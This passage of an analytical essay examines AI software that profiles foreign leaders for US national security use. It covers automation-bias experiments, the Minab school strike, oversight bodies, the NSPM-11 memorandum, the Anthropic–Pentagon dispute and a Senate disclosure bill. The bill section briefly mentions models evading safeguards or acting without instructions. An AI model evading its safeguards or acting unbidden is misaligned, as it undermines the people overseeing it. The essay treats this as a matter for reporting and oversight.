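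Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this loss "qualification attrition" and argues that an organisation can make a badly founded decision even when every analyst, program and manager along the way did a competent job. A short summary can keep the crucial assumption and a long report can bury it, so length is not the main problem. Hill offers a theory and does not measure how often the loss happens.

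Officials missed such caveats before AI too. In 1984, for example, American analysts gave the president no probabilities when they judged Soviet fears. Hill expects AI to add speed, volume and explanations that look complete. Defense One (2026) reported concern that AI-written text hides clues about its author that readers would otherwise use to judge the text. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, to study how to communicate AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers. Formal analytic standards help only if the caveats remain after later rewriting.

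### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output despite good reason to trust it.

People have died both when crews relied too heavily on a system and when they wrongly rejected its output. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which errors by Patriot missile systems and crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified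 the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Horowitz and Kahn studied when people defer to AI by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each partly hidden plane by its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

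People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that people learn its limits as they come to know it well.

The pattern is plausible, but people can change an answer without being biased. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice from a system described as well tested. Horowitz and Kahn also could not randomly assign people a background in AI, so some other difference between the groups may explain part of the curve.

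Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the original experiment who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background.

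Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. But this count appears to include people who started with the right answer and kept it. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions offered AI advice, so about 524 rounds included advice. The comparison uses 516 rounds, so it can hardly be limited to those in which the advice contradicted the cadet. The result on wrong advice is more convincing, because the cadets gave in to it less even though they were better at the task and it would therefore have contradicted them more often.

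Experiments in other armed forces have not found much automation bias either. One tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The results show that participants did not favour the AI, but they may still not have checked either source enough.

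In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets watch filmed encounters and decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes.

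These results are hard to reconcile with *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026), which states that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even demonstrably wrong ones. The rate probably depends a lot on the task. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Analysts and commanders might therefore give too little scrutiny to a prediction of war from a leader model that had correctly predicted a president's travel and appointments for two years.

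### Why a profile is harder to check than an aircraft

In the easier rounds of the aircraft experiments, a doubtful participant could compare the plane's wings and tail with a guide. The Australian cadets could ignore a wrong label because they could see whether the man on the screen was holding a rifle or a camera. An official deciding whether to threaten a leader can't check a forecast this way, because the leader's fear of his generals is not visible and the event that would test the forecast has not happened yet.

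A profile is also a story, and a good story can seem more likely than it is. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a leader fears his generals, an 80 per cent chance that this fear would make him avoid a public retreat, and a 70 per cent chance that he would then treat a private warning as an opportunity to back down. Each added step makes the account more persuasive, but the chance that all three are true is only 39 per cent (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7).

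Adding explanations to the software's output may make overreliance worse. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not judge its content. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In a study of brain scans, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendation was wrong. The Israeli participants also became more willing to rely on AI when they had more detail, which helps only if the advice is good.

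Officials also tend to accept a profile that matches what they already believe. Suppose a minister is 80 per cent sure that a leader is bluffing, and software that is right three times in four also predicts a bluff. If the software's prediction is independent of the minister's judgement, the minister should now be 92 per cent sure. If the software was trained on the same newspapers and reports that the minister read, its prediction may add almost nothing, but it will probably still feel like confirmation. The same minister might reject a profile that presented the leader as serious, as officials at first did in Davis and Arquilla's war game about Saddam Hussein. One person can therefore show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, depending on what the software predicts.

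Officers may be less wary of a profile than of a targeting recommendation. Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges for *AI, trust, and the war room* and found that they trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. However, the survey measured what officers said about imagined technologies used in a large war, not whether they would follow a particular piece of advice.

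### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission put the total at 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg reported that software called the Maven Smart System had recommended the site as a target, though this was not a case of leader modelling.

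Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI were to blame for the strike on an Iranian school, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan's headline is an example of lost caveats, since it omits that the officials described AI as one cause among several and that the Pentagon has published no findings. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

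The official inquiry began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

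David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if one did, that person could have relied too much on AI by approving a recommendation without checking it. If the press accounts are right, a newer photograph or a phone call might have exposed the mistake, but an analyst can't use a photograph to check whether a leader still fears his generals.

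### What might help

The easiest remedy is for analysts and officials to record their own judgement before they see the software's. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, which may be one reason the cadets so rarely followed wrong advice. But because every participant did it, the experiments did not measure how much it helped. A written first judgement also lets an agency check later whether the software improved its analysts' forecasts. That improvement can't be assumed, because Hill cites a 2024 review in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform whichever of the two was better alone. However, people who have put a wrong answer in writing may defend it against good advice.

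Software could also display rival profiles. In the invented example, the minister would see one profile in which the leader fears his generals and another in which he has already decided to invade, each with a probability and the likely effect of a private warning. There seems to be no published test of this with leader profiles, so support for it comes mostly from reasoning and from examples such as Davis's two models of Saddam. The profiles would need to use different evidence or assumptions, because two profiles from one language model could easily share a mistake. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn that widely shared AI systems reduce the diversity of thinking needed to notice a surprise.

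Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend making challenges to AI output a routine part of command, such as by assigning people to argue against it. They offer no experiment of their own, and colleagues may discount a dissenter who is only playing a part. *Engaging with AI* (2025) provides the closest evidence. It compared several ways of presenting AI advice and found that users became significantly better at following correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones when the AI's output included questions for them. Written explanations made little difference. An agency could therefore require an answer to "What would we expect to see if this profile were wrong?" before anyone acts on the profile. This takes little effort and is better supported by evidence than adding more explanation.

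The West Point results give some support for training, but the cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways and took part three years later. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short introduction to AI could make people trust it more without improving their judgment. In the aircraft task, participants learned immediately whether each practice answer was right. Analysts rarely get such feedback on their assessments of a leader, so their training should include old forecasts with known outcomes, especially convincing ones that proved wrong.

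A time limit on a profile's validity has the least experimental evidence behind it, although the reason for it is clear. Suppose a profile has a 70 per cent chance of being right today and a 5 per cent chance of becoming outdated each month. After a year, the chance that it is still right is 0.7 × 0.95¹², or about 38 per cent. In the example above, the chance that a private warning works would fall from 48 to 35 per cent, even with no change to the profile's text. The 5 per cent is a guess, and a death, a purge or a new war can make a profile outdated in a day, so the limit should include events as well as dates. If a profile expires during a crisis, officials may have nothing to replace it with, so it would be better for the software to keep showing it with a prominent warning until an analyst has reviewed the evidence again.

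## Rules, testing and outside oversight

An agency that chooses to adopt expiry warnings, rival profiles and recorded first judgements can drop them just as easily in a crisis. Several bodies in the United States could make it keep them, but none was set up with leader models in mind. Inspectors general can see the most but have no power to stop anything.

| Body | What it can see | What it can stop |
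|---|---|---|
| Reviewers inside an intelligence agency | Written assessments and the evidence behind them | Publication of an assessment |
| Military testers | How a system performs, if it is on their list | Full production of a major weapon until they have reported |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all of their department's records and staff | Nothing directly |
| Congressional committees | What agencies tell them, including in secret | Funding |
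| Courts | Evidence in a case that somebody is entitled to bring | Actions they find unlawful |

### Analytic standards

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for written analysis at American intelligence agencies. The 2015 version requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and point out when a judgement has changed. It also gives probability words fixed ranges, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55. In the earlier private-warning example, the briefer wrote "likely" about something with a 48 per cent chance. A reviewer who had the analyst's figures and applied the directive would have changed this to "roughly even chance".

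But the directive covers finished assessments, and much of a leader model's output is not a finished assessment. If an official questions a virtual president and acts on the answers, no analyst has written anything to review. A military staff planning how to pressure an adversary may also fall outside the directive, which binds intelligence agencies. Analysts can comply without learning whether their forecasts came true, because the directive calls for accuracy but does not require agencies to measure it. A language model can easily list its sources, add an alternative and pick the right probability word, so a profile could meet every formal requirement and still be wrong about the leader.

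### Military testers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently checks whether new weapons work before troops rely on them, and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46, saying that some of its work was redundant. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the office in early 2026. Defense News reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office was then overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that work.

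A leader model may never get onto the list. Kallisti is a research programme, and the CIA's chatbot belongs to a civilian agency, so the office would not normally test either.

The office's rules for testing AI would still be a good starting point. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a naval officer's study of how the armed services buy AI, describes a 2024 manual that requires the government to test software on data independent of the contractor's training data. This is the right rule for a leader model, but a commercial language model was probably trained on accounts of the leader's past decisions, so testers would need to test it on forecasts of new ones. Courtney also finds that the Army, Navy and Air Force each decide how much evidence is enough and need not review one another's results. One service could therefore buy software that another had already found inadequate.

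In the defence act signed in December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models, with standards for performance, testing and ethical use. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 GAO report in which officials said that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's existing guidelines. Bureaucracy Times, a small website, reports in *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) that, according to a GAO audit that month, the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70 per cent understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished.

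### Inspectors general, Congress and the courts

An inspector general works inside a department but also reports to Congress, and can demand records that no outsider would get. In 2024, the DoD Inspector General reviewed how the Pentagon was carrying out its AI strategy and found that the responsible office was still developing its implementation plan. Audits like this check whether an organisation is doing what it said it would. An inspector with the right clearances could go further and compare a leader model's forecasts with what happened, if somebody had kept the forecasts. The defence secretary can block an inquiry on national security grounds but must then tell Congress, and the CIA's director has a similar power. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, along with many others, in January 2025.

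In Congress, the armed services committees oversee the military, the intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, and the foreign affairs committees oversee diplomacy. A model of an adversary leader could concern all three. Because Project Grant combines military and intelligence data, each committee could easily assume that another is watching it. Committees can cut off a programme's funding, but they must first know enough about it to see a reason to do so. They also depend on the executive's cooperation, as members learned when they demanded the findings on the Minab school strike.

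Courts review very little of this work. A foreign president is unlikely to sue in an American court over a psychological profile, and the government can often withhold secret evidence from anyone who does sue. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, supervises some of the surveillance that might feed a profile. It reviews how agencies collect and handle the information but does not assess the quality of the resulting profile.

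Americans have a more direct interest, because foreign leaders talk to American executives, journalists and relatives, so an agency that intercepts a leader's calls also records the Americans on the other end. Rules approved by the attorney general limit how agencies keep and search information about Americans, but engineers cannot easily remove a particular conversation from a model trained on it. Software can also connect scattered public facts about a person much faster than an analyst could. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued that lawmakers did not anticipate this kind of surveillance when they wrote existing law.

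### Rules for weapons, not for advice

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires weapon designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Congress also requires the defence secretary to report waivers of the directive, under *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. None of these rules apply to a leader model, even one whose advice leads to a war, because it only gives advice.

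Even some proposals to broaden the directive would leave this gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. That definition would probably cover parts of Maven, but it would not cover software that recommends which threat to make. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September and review it every year. The update could cover advisory software only if its drafters extended the directive beyond weapons.

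Legal controls apply mainly when somebody acts on the advice, and they depend on who acts and how openly. Suppose software identifies a ruler's dependence on one general as the pressure point. The government could use it in three ways:

- Diplomacy: an ambassador privately tells the general what his country would gain from peace. The State Department and the White House can approve this as ordinary business, with no special report to Congress.
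- A military information operation: a command sends the general's officers messages suggesting that the ruler plans to replace him. Military commanders or the defence secretary approve it, and a 2019 law requires quarterly briefings to the defence committees on significant operations of this kind.
- Covert action: the CIA spreads the same story while hiding the American role. The president must approve this in a written "finding", and the intelligence committees must normally hear about it before it begins.

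The boundaries are not as clear as the list suggests. The law defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad while intending to hide the United States' role, but it excludes traditional military activities. The 2019 law counts secret military information operations as traditional military activities. An official who assigns the job to a military command instead of the CIA may therefore avoid needing a presidential finding and change which committees hear about it, even if the message and its recipients are the same.

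The law does not require a finding to mention that software chose the pressure point. Developers could have the software show what approval and reporting each suggested action would need. This would discourage officials from treating a private warning and a secret smear as interchangeable items on a ranked list.

### What happened to the 2024 framework

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, and the White House issued an accompanying framework for using AI in national security. Two of the framework's prohibitions were relevant to leader models. Agencies could not use AI to infer a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason, though profiling a hostile leader would probably have qualified as one. They also could not distribute intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning the reader. For uses the framework called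 high-impact, agencies had to assess the risks and test the system before relying on it.

The framework is no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and says commanders and agency heads remain accountable. It gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for governing AI in national security systems and to issue a classified annex.

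NSPM-11 itself does not require a warning on AI-written intelligence. That is a significant loss, because the CIA had already produced a report that, according to Semafor, no human helped to write. The new policy or the annex could restore the requirement, but the public would not see it if it were in the annex.

Commentators disagree about the direction of the change. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" after the administration's early deregulation. The civil liberties group EPIC takes the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights. The memorandum's surveillance clause supports EPIC's concern because it forbids only surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful". An agency with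 legal authority to collect Americans' conversations with a foreign leader can feed them to a model without breaking that clause.

### The case for speed

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy describes military AI as a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for the newest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement, presumably including the test office's manual. Commands face a review of their spending on exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

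The department has a point. Approval to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months, according to Courtney, and AI models improve a great deal in that time. An agency that relied on a model as weak as Llama 4 Scout would score speeches much less accurately than one using GPT-5. Soldiers and analysts also find faults that laboratory tests miss. An adversary's agencies may not wait for the Americans to finish testing.

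Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept that many of the old barriers deserved to be removed, but say the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it is now adopting so quickly. In May it went from one supplier of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff and facilities. Generative models also change constantly, so a single test before deployment soon goes out of date. Kane and Chaudhry argue that skipping evaluation does not speed up adoption in the end, because operators stop using tools that fail in ways nobody warned them about.

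They also criticise NSPM-11 for not naming an office to ensure that AI is reliable. This is only partly fair, because the memorandum required the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. But it does not specify who must apply those methods to a particular system, and it provides no money for doing so.

The strategy requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Defense One noted that it never explicitly withdrew the department's long-standing preference for meaningful human control, so commanders may disagree about whether that preference still applies. The contract requirement changes little for AI that models foreign leaders, because profiling a foreign president is already lawful.

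The case for adopting new versions quickly is much weaker for leader models than for most office software. An analyst can usually tell within days whether a new program summarises documents well, but it takes longer to tell whether it accurately predicts what a president will do. Suppose an agency gets 20 checkable forecasts a month from its leader model. After ten months it has 200, enough for a reasonable test. But if it has replaced the underlying model every month, it has only 20 forecasts from each version. Even if a version is right to give each of 20 events a 70 per cent chance, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them could easily happen by luck.

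The agency could avoid this by running the old and new versions side by side on the same questions before switching. Testing both would take longer than 30 days, but officials could use the new model for translation and summaries in the meantime. The strategy's plan to fund AI partly according to how much people use it is also a poor fit for profiling, because a profile with a good story may be popular whether or not it is right.

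### Suppliers' limits and the Anthropic dispute

AI companies can also restrict how customers use their models. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic's terms for military work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. By September, according to Emil Michael, the official in charge of the move, about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work on Claude had moved to other suppliers (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

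The government objects that a private company should not decide how the country fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. The America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. This argument is serious because company executives do not answer to voters, and a government would not want its supplier to change a leader model in the middle of a crisis. Anthropic replied that its limits reflected what its models could do safely, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

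Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude provided weak oversight. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called them "a purely contractual limit" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see what the military did with Claude. The version for national security users recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not read them. The terms also expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so they would have allowed the military to use Claude to profile Putin and search for his pressure points.

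A supplier knows things an outside inspector does not, such as where its model tends to fail. The dispute also let judges, reporters and Congress see contract terms that might otherwise never have become public. But a company's main sanction is to stop selling, which has little effect on a customer with eight other suppliers.

The courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and that the designation was arbitrary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, as Bot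 Mutiny reported in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

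Both cases concern what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms. Neither gives a supplier the right to impose limits on the military, and even the California court said the department was free to choose another supplier. NSPM-11 further narrows a supplier's influence by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. This protects soldiers from a sudden shutdown, but it also means that a company that found a serious fault in a leader model would have to persuade the agency using it to act.

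### The Senate bill

A bill now in the Senate would at least make suppliers disclose such faults. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 comes from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. It would apply, with some further conditions, to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, sets out its main terms:

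- The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue the reporting rules.
- Companies would describe their security measures, who can reach the model's internal parameters, and any past cases of the model evading safeguards or acting without instructions.
- They would confirm at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.
- They would report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

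The sponsors emphasise different risks. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks spoke of insider threats and theft by adversaries. The terms are closer to Banks's concern. The Pentagon would learn much more about its suppliers, but it would not have to disclose how it uses their models. A commercial model could be secure and well behaved and still give bad forecasts when an agency uses it to simulate a foreign leader. Small firms that build profiling tools on top of a larger company's model would probably fall below the threshold.

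Vincent reported the proposal on 8 October. No committee appears to have voted on it since, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors could reintroduce it or try to attach it to a larger defence bill.

### Rules elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act is much stricter than American federal law on civilian AI, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Without that exemption, a tool for finding psychological pressure points might fall under the act's ban on certain AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions. If a company sells the same model to civilians, the act still applies to that use.

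In 2021, NATO adopted principles for military AI that call for lawfulness, accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, human ability to intervene, and efforts to reduce bias. The principles are not limited to weapons, and a reviewer of a leader model would need the traceability they call for. But NATO has no inspectors to enforce them, so each member decides whether its own software complies.

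The main international talks, at the United Nations in Geneva, concern autonomous weapons and so have the same gap as Directive 3000.09. Since 2024 the General Assembly has also discussed military AI more broadly, and those discussions could eventually cover decision support. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who followed a leader model's advice without question would still satisfy that agreement. A ban on leader models would also be almost impossible to verify, because ordinary intelligence analysis uses the same computers and much of the same software.

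### Records a reviewer would need

Reviewers of any kind depend on what the agency has kept. For each recommendation that reaches a senior official, the file should contain:

- Sources: every document and recording the system used, with its date and origin and a note of any information about Americans. A reviewer could then remove a doubtful intercept and run the forecast again.
- Model version: the exact model, the instructions, the leader's profile and settings such as temperature. The agency would need its own stored copy, because a supplier may withdraw a version within months.
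- Forecasts: the original probabilities, with precise questions and deadlines, in a form that nobody can edit later.
- Alternatives considered: the other profiles and pressures, including concessions and doing nothing, with any dissent and the reasons for the final choice.
- Outcomes: what the government did and how the leader responded. If officials changed the recommended threat before making it, the result is not a fair test of the original.

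Such a file would be a valuable target for spies, since it would show an adversary how to mislead the system. Officials who expect an inspector to read it may also put less in writing. An agency could limit both problems by having a small separate office keep the files and letting reviewers read them only on its premises. The software could record most of the first three items automatically, at little cost.

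People would have to record the alternatives and the outcomes, but a GAO review of how agencies buy AI found that those it examined, including the Pentagon, were not yet systematically collecting lessons even from their purchases. Recording what a foreign leader did after a threat is harder, because the evidence may arrive years later, when the analysts have moved on and the agency has replaced the model several times.
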